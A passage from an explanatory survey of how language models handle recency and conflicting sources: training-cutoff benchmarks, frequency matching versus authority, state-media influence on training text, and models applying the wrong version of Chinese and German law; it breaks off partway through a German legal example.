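Zhu and colleagues plotted the figure against the date of the text, using text from before each model's release. A rising line means the model predicts newer text less well. They read this as nostalgia, and would read a falling line as neophilia. The line rose for BBC news but was almost flat for Wikipedia.

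An article's date is a better guide to the age of its subject for the BBC than for Wikipedia. One Wikipedia article from January 2017, for example, was called "History of India" and didn't need to contain anything new. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify a sample of about 500 texts, and it labelled 97.83% of the Wikipedia texts as historical and 91.86% of the BBC texts as recent. The flat line for Wikipedia therefore shows that most of the "new" articles were about old events, not that a model is equally familiar with old and new ones.

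The rising line for news is ambiguous too, because Zhu and colleagues treated a model's release date as its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* points out that the release date is only the latest possible cutoff. If a model's training data ended eight months before release, news from those months would be harder to predict because the model had never seen it, not because of nostalgia. The text itself can also change. For scientific preprints, the figure fell sharply around March 2024, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers had begun to write more like chatbots.

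Bits per character, like perplexity, measures a model's familiarity with wording, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of which opinions the model adopts. A model with a low figure for the 2024 posts about the one-month deposit cap might still answer "two months" when asked for the legal maximum. Most of the characters in a post have no bearing on the size of the cap, so the average could improve a lot without any change in the answer. A test of belief has to compare "one month" and "two months" as answers to the same question.

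### How knowledge thins out before the cutoff

A simpler approach is to ask about events whose dates are known. *LLMLagBench* uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. Its researchers chose them by hand from 8,415 candidates, keeping those that nobody could have reliably answered before the event. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm finds the dates at which the average score drops.

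Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the model's cutoff, almost two years after the scores first dropped. Some of that first drop reflects caution, because the model declined to answer 28.7% of the questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. GPT-OSS-120B's only drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff.

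Separate training stages may not fully explain why some models have two drops. In the benchmark's results, at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same week. A shared source of web text could explain the timing. So could a change in the difficulty of the questions, though GPT-4o and Grok 3 show no drop at that point.

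*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) controls for question difficulty. It contains 200 multiple-choice questions about finance and economic policy for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Li, Wan and colleagues also tested older models, which had to guess because they were released before the months they were asked about. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 50.2 percentage points lower in the last four months of a 13-month period than in the first four. The older models' accuracy fell by only 3.9 points on the same questions, so harder questions explain little of the decline.

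In some models, accuracy declines gradually. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and levelled out in June 2026, the month Anthropic gives as its cutoff. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped from 37.0% to 27.2% between January and February 2025, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Anthropic says Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025 but its knowledge is reliable only to February. The last several months of training text seem to have had hardly any measurable effect on its accuracy. Li and colleagues caution that the date of the drop is imprecise, but even the latest plausible date, April 2025, is before July.

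By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had some knowledge of events after the cutoffs that OpenAI states, and their accuracy levelled out only in June 2026. A published cutoff is therefore only a rough guide, since a model's knowledge can end earlier or later.

Models' knowledge of new words also thins out near their cutoff. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 recent Korean words and dated each by its earliest known use. In a comparison of five models, all did worse on newer words than on older ones, and each could define only 13–30% of the words that first appeared in its own cutoff year.

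A likely explanation is that people keep writing about an event for years, so a law passed a month before the cutoff has had only a month of coverage. This supports Hollis Robbins's view that models lag behind new ideas, and is evidence against the worry that the latest commentary dominates. Commentary from the final months before the cutoff seems to have the least influence, though this matters less for an old rumour like the one about deposits.

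### When a model knows both versions

Thinning explains why a model may not know a new fact, but not why a model that knows the new fact still gives the old one. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the two OLMo 2 base models for the most recent holder of a title or host of an event, such as the last city to hold the Summer Olympics. Only 4% of the answers were current as of 2023, while 81% had once been correct but were out of date, and the rest were wrong altogether. Yet when choosing a verb tense, the same models treated 2023 or 2024 as the present.

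Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, distinguished between models not knowing the newer fact and preferring the older one. They collected 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person replaced another in a post such as head of government, chief executive or head coach. They asked four small open models who holds the post, without giving a date, and compared the probabilities of the two names. The earlier holder's name was more probable in 53–54% of cases, a slight lean towards the older fact.

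Among the cases where a model could produce the newer name when the question included a suitable date, the models favoured the older name by default in 4.1–10.3%. Putting a date at the start of the question corrected 61–81% of these errors. So the problem is real but fairly uncommon for office holders, at least in these models.

Vietnam provides a much stronger case, which concerns institutional facts. On 1 July 2025 the country merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province an old address now belongs to. At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform. Yet when the question contained no date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%.

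Supplying the date corrected many answers about the same addresses, so the models knew about the new provinces even when they answered with the old ones. This is broadly what the volume effect would predict, since decades of writing about the old provinces outweigh a year or so about the new ones. The questions may exaggerate the problem, because an address that uses an abolished ward or district could itself prompt a model to answer with the old province.

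Where the date appears also matters. Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt for 12 models that were answering without step-by-step reasoning, and ten of them still named only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. For most models, putting the date in the question worked better. The follow-up was small (80 addresses), but it fits the finding that a system prompt can change the year a model states without changing much else.

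### Where the results conflict

Some measurements show performance dropping abruptly at the training cutoff, while others show a gradual decline. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff, September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff, January 2025. Human forecasters found the questions from before and after these cutoffs about equally hard.

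Both patterns can be real. People tend to write forecasting questions about prominent events, which get heavy coverage within days. A Korean slang word or a month's car sales figures may take a year or more to be mentioned as often. If so, how sharp the boundary is would depend on how quickly people write about a fact, and a famous court ruling would reach a model sooner than a technical change to deposit rules.

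The other conflict is over whether naming a date or version helps. It helped with office holders and with Vietnamese provinces. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programming, using 29 versions of three software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that maintainers add, change and remove over time. Stating the version in the prompt made no measurable difference, while supplying the documentation raised accuracy by 10–20 points. The results may differ because writers often put a year next to a fact, but programmers seldom put a version number next to a line of code.

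In the same study, most models did worse on the newest versions of functions that had changed, and Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to the training cutoff did not explain the decline. For unchanged functions, a useful control, accuracy was nearly flat from the oldest version to the newest. The maintainers' decisions are rather like institutional facts, so this result is mildly encouraging for models' accuracy on a deposit cap that parliament has not changed since 2004. But people have insisted online that the cap works differently than it does, which rarely happens with an unchanged function.

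## Does repetition count for more than authority?

Repetition often counts for more than authority, and thousands of posts can outweigh an official source. But the two are hard to separate, because models learn which kinds of source to favour partly from how often other text agrees with those sources, and official bodies can gain influence by publishing in bulk.

### When documents disagree

Suppose many documents contain the sentence "The legal maximum deposit, in months of rent, is ...", with the same wording up to the number. In $a$ documents the number is two, and in $b$ documents it is one. A model that gives "two" the probability $p$ and "one" the remaining $1-p$ adds this much to the sum that training reduces:

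$$-a \log p - b \log(1-p)$$

The expression is lowest when $a/p = b/(1-p)$, so the best value is

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The model does best when its probability for each claim equals that claim's share of the documents. This behaviour is known as frequency matching.

Suppose that 6,000 documents state the two-month cap, and a year of controversy adds 9,000 that wrongly give it as one month. A frequency-matching model would assign the true rule a probability of 6,000/15,000, or 40%. If parliament had instead cut the cap to one month, but only 1,500 documents had reported the change by the training cutoff, the model would assign the old rule a probability of 6,000/7,500, or 80%.

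| What parliament did | Documents saying two months | Documents saying one month | Probability of "two months" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 | 9,000 | 40% | Two months |
| Cut the cap to one month | 6,000 | 1,500 | 80% | One month |

A chatbot that always gave the most probable answer would be wrong in both cases, repeating recent commentary in the first and giving an outdated answer in the second. The same mechanism produces both errors. The formula contains no dates, so 9,000 mistaken documents from the 1990s would distort the answer as much as 9,000 from last year.

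The second error is easier to correct. The two versions will be equally common once 4,500 more documents have mentioned the new cap, and a real change in the law gives landlords, tenants and lawyers a reason to write them. Correcting the first error would take 3,000 more documents saying that the cap is still two months, and people seldom write that a law hasn't changed. Fact-checkers and tenants' advice pages are the main exceptions.

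The calculation assumes that the text before the number doesn't distinguish the two groups of documents, but usually it does. Suppose 5,000 of the 6,000 correct documents are in formal legal prose, but only 500 of the 9,000 mistaken ones are. After formal prose, the best probability for "two months" is 5,000/5,500, or 91%. After casual prose, it is 1,000/9,500, or 11%. The model still matches frequencies, but separately for each kind of text, so its answer depends on which kind the question resembles. Authority can therefore affect the answer even though the training sum contains no term for it.

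### How often a model must see a fact

There is good evidence that frequency affects what models can recall. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts, such as the location of France's capital, in 12 languages. OLMo-7B is a predecessor of OLMo 2, and its training data is also public. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

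Late in training, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore improved recall by roughly the same amount. The correlation was already as strong after 125 billion tokens. In English, the rule that the model recalls a fact if at least 108 documents contain both terms correctly predicted 82% of the results.

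Some rare facts were exceptions. The model could sometimes give an answer in Catalan that rarely appears in Catalan text, because it had learned the fact in English. This transfer was limited and mostly involved names.

These facts are undisputed, though, so the study shows how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact, but not which of two conflicting claims it will state. All three counts in the deposit example, including the 1,500 documents about a new cap, are far above the threshold of 108. If that threshold applied here, a model like OLMo would have learned both caps. The counting method couldn't predict which cap the model would give, because it doesn't check what a document asserts.

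### Whether the truth has an advantage

If models only match frequencies, they should assign a true claim no higher probability than an equally common false one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

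A frequency-matching model should give the correct solution 50% of the probability. Checking this is harder than it sounds. If a random error could take ten forms, the model might spread the other 50% over all ten, at 5% each. A researcher who compared the correct solution with just one wrong solution would see 50% against 5% and conclude that the model strongly preferred the truth. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

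$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct solution, and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the probabilities it assigns to the $n$ possible wrong ones. The baseline for this measure is 50% regardless of $n$.

| Weights in the model | Share on the correct solution, random errors | Share on the correct solution, one consistent false rule |
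|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

In the model with 86 million weights, the truth had a modest advantage over random errors. Comparing the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the corpus would have given 77.6%, three times as far above the baseline as the actual result. Small models put a lot of probability on wrong solutions they never saw, so their low figures don't mean that they preferred errors. In a similar test, a model with 3.5 million weights gave the correct answer only 64.1% even after training on a corpus with no errors.

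The truth had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. The figures are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7–49.3%. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights showed the same contrast, scoring 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a consistent false rule.

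The likely reason is that a model can learn a consistent rule, true or false, and use it to predict the next solution, but it can't predict random errors. In a further test the errors looked varied, but one digit in the problem determined each of them. The larger models could learn this pattern, and the share on the correct solution fell to 43–45%. In one unexplained exception, the correct solution still had the larger share (55.6% at 86 million weights) when a consistent rule spoiled only the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. The first version of the paper argued that models favour truth because true systems are simpler to describe, but the revised version withdraws this claim after its controls failed to support it.

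When the two sides were unequal, frequency mattered a great deal. When false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, the same proportion as in the deposit example, models ranked the consistent false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still got 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected if probability matched frequency.

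These models' training data included no authors, dates or institutions, so the experiment can't show how models weigh opinion against law. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and nobody had fine-tuned them to give truthful answers. The experiment tests whether next-token training favours truth by itself, and mathematics is a favourable case because correct solutions follow rules that a model can learn and reuse. The deposit cap follows no such rule, and "two months" is as easy to learn as "one month", so the result for a consistent false rule is more relevant here.

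Another of the tests is closer to institutional facts. Krestnikov took Wikipedia paragraphs and made a false copy of each by swapping names consistently, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of both, models ranked the true paragraph higher in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs.

The contrast between random and consistent errors suggests that rumours would do less damage when they contradict each other than when they all repeat the same wrong number. If the 9,000 mistaken documents were split evenly between one month, six weeks and three months, each false figure would get 20% and the true one would lead with 40%.

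### Popular falsehoods

People repeat many false claims on the web in much the same form. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions test for what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are probable in its training text.

The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did best, answering 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. But bigger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 said you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said the mirror would shatter. Lin and colleagues had predicted this, because a larger model reproduces its training text more closely, including its mistakes.

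Some of the questions are about institutional facts. When asked which relative you can't marry in California, GPT-3 named first cousins, although they can marry there. As in the deposit example, the model repeated a widespread belief about the law instead of stating the law. But neither that belief nor the mirror superstition is recent, so the benchmark is evidence about repetition and not about recency.

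The benchmark also exaggerates how often GPT-3 was wrong on ordinary questions, because Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the 817 questions by testing a longer list on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. They inferred, without counts, that the false answers were common in the training text.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Later work found that truthfulness rises again beyond a certain model size, and developers now routinely fine-tune chatbots. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer of similar length and format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, probably came close to human performance on that version.

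*Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that, even in the new version, surface features such as the number of negations and hedges in an answer help to identify the true one without the question. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) finds signs of contamination in TruthfulQA, meaning that its questions or answers have probably entered training data. This matters here because the best-known myths are also the ones that people have debunked most often. A model could learn every correction in TruthfulQA and still repeat a new rumour about deposits that nobody has corrected.

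### How a model learns which sources to favour

TruthfulQA also led to a theory of why models don't always give the most common answer. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that accurate sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to recognise this group, which they called a truthful persona, and continue a text as a member would. This resembles the split between formal and casual documents in the deposit example, except that the model would apply what it learned about a source on one subject to others.

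They tested the idea by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. On unrelated questions, the share of its answers that an automated grader judged truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. A model can't learn about the weather from the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality, so the training must have changed something more general than individual facts.

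A second experiment used artificial arithmetic equations from several labelled sources. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. In one version of the data, some sources nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. Models trained on this data correctly extended a source's habits to symbols they had never seen it use. In the other version, each source was right about different symbols, and the models could give wrong answers even for the most truthful source. Joshi and colleagues could also read both the true and the false answer from a model's activations before it replied, so the model had apparently worked out both and then selected one.

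It is less clear whether the features that define a truthful persona have much to do with truth. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged that the features might be superficial. The right answer to many TruthfulQA questions is "no", and a model could learn to give that answer out of habit. Joshi and colleagues could also predict only moderately well from a question alone whether Alpaca would answer truthfully. More recently, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examined such internal signals of truthfulness on four benchmarks and concluded that they rely on superficial resemblance.

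Style affects what a model learns from conflicting text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies for each. For example, one version appeared in five newspaper-style texts and the other in five social media-style texts. After fine-tuning Llama 2 on both, they checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. The model favored the newspaper version in 60.7% of tests and scientific reports over social media in 59.1%, where 50% would mean no preference. It favored correctly spelled text over misspelled text by a similar margin. In Pythia, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size and reached 77.3%.

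Their next experiment helps to explain where such preferences come from. They attributed some biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and added unsourced texts that mostly agreed with one group. Then they introduced new people, each described by one text from each group, with the two texts disagreeing. The model favoured the group that the unsourced texts had supported earlier, and the preference grew as that support became more lopsided. The method could even reverse the original preference for newspapers over novels when nine unsourced texts agreed with the novel for every one that agreed with the newspaper.

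So authority in a model may itself come from repetition, with a source gaining weight when a lot of other text agrees with it. If the rest of the web agrees with government sites on thousands of other subjects, that record could lead a model to favor their account of the Tenancy Act in a dispute about deposits. But each side in this experiment had exactly one text about the new people, so the results don't show whether a good record would still count for more when a source is outnumbered by 9,000 posts to 6,000. Li, Cao and colleagues also caution that they used invented data and fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

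In another version of the experiment, all the biographies cited the same newspaper and only the issue numbers differed. The model learned to favour issues numbered above or below 1,000, depending on which range the other texts supported. In principle, then, a model could learn to favour either later or earlier issues of a source, depending on the text around them.

### Official sources against repeated posts

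The most direct comparison of authority and repetition uses documents placed in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims. The claims were about fictional people, places and products, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them. The sources were also fictional and included government agencies, local newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

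The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the answer:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

If a model gives claim A a 50% chance against a competing claim B when neither has a source, and 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the government is 10 percentage points. On average, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

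The ranking was easy to overturn. The researchers set a government table against a social media claim and presented that claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming two users as its source | 6.2 points |

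All the models switched to the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, whether or not a second person supported it. When one table named two users, the models stayed with the government's claim. Two independent witnesses are better evidence than one person saying something twice, but the models responded mainly to the repeated text. People show a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate if they have heard it before.

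Adding an instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and kept one of them, the "teacher", unchanged. They showed the teacher a prompt without repetition, and showed the other copy, the "student", both that prompt and one in which a table appeared twice. Training then reduced

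$$0.2\, D(T_{\text{once}}, S_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\, D(T_{\text{once}}, S_{\text{twice}})$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two answers, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary behaviour close to the original. The second penalises the student when the repetition changes its answer.

Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest cut came in tests of a government claim against a repeated claim with no source, where the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. Against social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The training examples had included only newspapers and individuals, so what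 the student learned carried over to other kinds of source.

All of this concerns documents that a model reads while answering, where the two claims are labeled and side by side, so the model can compare them. In pretraining, the Tenancy Act and the posts about it are scattered among trillions of tokens, and each changes the model's weights separately. The remedy also requires the same prompt with and without the repetition, and nobody has a copy of the web in which each claim appears only once. Developers can instead make chosen sources count for more in pretraining, but that is a different technique with its own evidence.

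The findings apply more directly to chatbots that search the web, especially if the search engine ranks new pages higher and returns five posts about the rumour alongside one copy of the Act. Even there, the tests were simpler than real use. Each model had to choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning step by step, and the tests repeated the same table, whereas real posts paraphrase each other.

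### Institutions that publish in bulk

The deposit example compares one official text with thousands of posts, but many institutions produce enormous amounts of text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from state media alone. Waight and colleagues investigated in *Nature* whether such output changes what models write. Their six studies begin with China and end with a comparison of 37 countries.

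The study compared two sets of Chinese articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus that draws on Common Crawl. One set contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

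Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other websites, much like the outdated copies of Wikipedia articles that Cheng and colleagues found. When a scripted passage appears on an unrelated site, a model receives the wording without the label showing its source. In such cases, repetition removes the information a model would need to judge the text's authority, whether the source would have counted for or against it.

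Commercial models had evidently been trained on this material. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles, the models completed 3–10% of the phrases. This was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the rest of the corpus.

To test whether training on such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of CulturaX containing neither. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The other two sets had the same effect, but more weakly.

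The two kinds of news had the same topics, dates and number of documents, so those factors can't explain the difference. Greater authority is also an unlikely explanation, because both kinds came from state-controlled media. The content of the scripts must explain part of the difference. Consistency may also contribute, since Waight and colleagues suggest that models pick up key ideas more easily when the phrasing stays the same. That would fit the finding that small models can't filter out a consistent false rule, though the two experiments measured very different things.

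Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on commercial models, so the researchers compared answers in different languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they did so about half the time. Questions from real users gave a similar result.

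The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's media, the more a model's answers in the country's language tended to favour the government, compared with its answers in English. The studies originally used models that are now old, but Waight and colleagues repeated three of them on models current in 2026, and the main findings held. The newer models completed far more of the state media phrases.

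The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and text by ordinary Chinese speakers may also be more favourable to China than English text is. The retraining experiment is the strongest evidence of cause, but it used a small model that had been trained on little Chinese text before. Most of the studies also measured how favourable an answer sounded, not whether it was correct, and praise for a government isn't an institutional fact even when a ministry wrote it.

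The results still suggest that repetition can favour institutions over the public. A publicity department can have the same message printed in hundreds of newspapers, while a parliament publishes an Act once and leaves it to others to repeat. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text, phrase it consistently, and write in a language that has little other training text and few speakers abroad. Their smaller study of 41 official vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries suggests that public health bodies can influence models in the same way. A deposit cap in a small country with its own language might therefore influence models more than the same cap in an English-speaking country, where posts about other countries' rules would compete with it.

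## In law, do models apply the rule that governs the case?

Models often apply the wrong version of a law when an older version governs the case. In the largest test, nine models usually found the right provisions for disputes under China's new Civil Code, but rarely for disputes that older statutes still governed. In smaller studies, models made the opposite error, presenting a superseded rule as current.

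### Why old law still decides cases

A legislature can amend a statute by changing part of its text, or repeal it by ending its legal force. In common-law countries such as the United States and India, courts also make binding rules, and a later court can overrule an earlier decision, declaring that judges should no longer follow it. New statutes are generally not retroactive, so a court in 2026 may have to apply wording that has since been amended or repealed.

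Old judgments can also expose models to outdated law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law as it stood in September 2026 and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. Most of these judgments were presumably right when the courts issued them, so they are authoritative sources, but a model that learns from them also has to learn when each rule applied. Few benchmarks can test this, since only nine of the 53 legal benchmarks that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined record which version of a statute the correct answer relies on.

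### Old disputes under a new code

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced nine statutes, including the Contract Law and the Marriage Law. Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the Code in half of them and the older statutes in the other half. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016, for example, would generally use the older law.

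Each model read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that apply. The researchers took the provisions the court had cited as the correct answer and scored the model's list against them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{provisions on both lists, in the same version}}{\text{provisions on either list}}$$

Suppose the court relied on two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model that named one of them, along with the Civil Code's version of the other, would score 1/2. If it also named a provision that the court hadn't used, its score would fall to 1/3.

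Huang and colleagues ran four rounds, each with 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases drawn at random. The nine models scored 0.70–0.84 on new-law cases and 0.01–0.24 on old-law cases. They could evidently find the relevant area of law, since they did well on the new-law cases, but they applied the wrong version of the law to the old-law cases.

The lowest scores are too low to result from guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 on new-law cases and 0.014 on old-law cases, so it chose the Code almost every time. If it had picked the version of the law at random, but found the right provisions as reliably as it did in new-law cases, it would have scored about 0.41 on both.

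The types of error confirm this. After weighting for the number of laws in each case, the models cited the Code where an older statute governed in 69–94% of their errors, depending on the model. They made the reverse error in at most 14%, and cited neither version in the rest.

These scores depend heavily on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.42 on the equal mix the researchers chose, but it would average about 0.74 if only one case in ten fell under the old statutes. A benchmark with few old cases could therefore make a model look competent even if it failed nearly all of them.

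### A default, not a gap in knowledge

The models might have chosen the Code because they didn't know the older statutes. Huang and colleagues tested this with 50 questions. In each, they quoted a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or its predecessor. One provision was the old inheritance rule under which grandchildren take the share of a parent who has died. The Code extends this rule to the children of a dead brother or sister. The models scored 0.88–1.00, where guessing would give 0.50.

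Another 16 questions described a situation in general terms, such as a dispute over events before the Code took effect, and asked which law applies. All the models scored above 0.80, so they could usually recognise both versions and state the rule for choosing between them.

The researchers then added hints to the instructions. In the weaker hint, they told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, but didn't say which law to prefer. In the stronger hint, they added a short account of non-retroactivity and its exceptions. The table shows the results for five of the models, all reasoning step by step before answering.

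| Model | New-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, weaker hint | Old-law cases, stronger hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

The weaker hint, a reminder to think about timing, is more informative because it can't teach a model the old Contract Law, so any improvement must come from knowledge the model already had. The results therefore suggest that the models default to the newer law unless something prompts them to check the date.

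Reasoning skill made little difference unless models were given a hint. Without one, models that did well on a widely used coding benchmark were hardly any better on old-law cases (a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order). With the stronger hint, the correlation rose to 0.76. More reasoning sometimes lowered scores when there was no hint. Qwen3-30B scored 0.292 when it answered directly, the highest of the nine models without a hint, but the version that reasons first scored only 0.020.

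Huang and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the written reasoning. At each point where a model named a law or discussed when one applies, they measured its uncertainty about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one token and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. The stronger hint raised Qwen3-30B's average entropy from 0.315 to 0.462, while its score rose from 0.020 to 0.450. Accuracy and entropy also rose in the other three models in this part of the study. This fits the idea that a hint makes a model reconsider a choice it would otherwise make too quickly, though entropy doesn't show which alternatives it considered.

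It is less clear how much of the improvement is better judgement. The researchers tried the hints only on old-law cases, where any push towards older law raises the score. The same push might cause errors in new-law cases. Their results for newer models, tested without hints, suggest such a trade-off. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.124 on old-law cases and 0.788 on new-law cases when it answered directly, and 0.406 and 0.688 with a little reasoning. It gained much more than it lost, but part of the gain looks like a shift in preference from newer to older law.

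The gap is shrinking in newer models. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323 on old-law cases and 0.717 on new-law cases, compared with 0.014 and 0.820 for Claude Opus 4.6. Every newer model that Huang and colleagues tested still did better on new-law cases.

Models' knowledge of versions is also patchier than the quiz on the Code suggests. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models which version of a Chinese law was in force on a given date, such as the Arbitration Law on 2 March 1998. The best model was right 61% of the time. Recognising the right version was much easier than recalling it. When the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force, several models reached 91–93% with reasoning switched on.

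About 85% of the wrong answers in the recall test had the right law but the wrong version label, and GPT-5.4 often left the label out. Some of these models may have learned the content of the law but not its official name. The Civil Code is an unusually easy case because all its provisions took effect on one well-known date. For a minor amendment to a less famous statute, missing knowledge could matter as much as the default.

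### The blood sample of March 2017

Prior and colleagues tested models on 312 questions about six German laws, on subjects from tax to criminal procedure. An AI model first wrote 697 questions from successive versions of the laws. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then discarded more than half, often because an amendment had changed only the wording or because both versions led to the same result.

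In one question, police stop a motorist on 3 March 2017 who smells of alcohol and slurs his speech. A police officer orders a blood sample. A judge is on duty and could have decided, but the officer deliberately doesn't ask, believing that the police can decide such matters themselves. Was the order lawful? The answer takes five steps:

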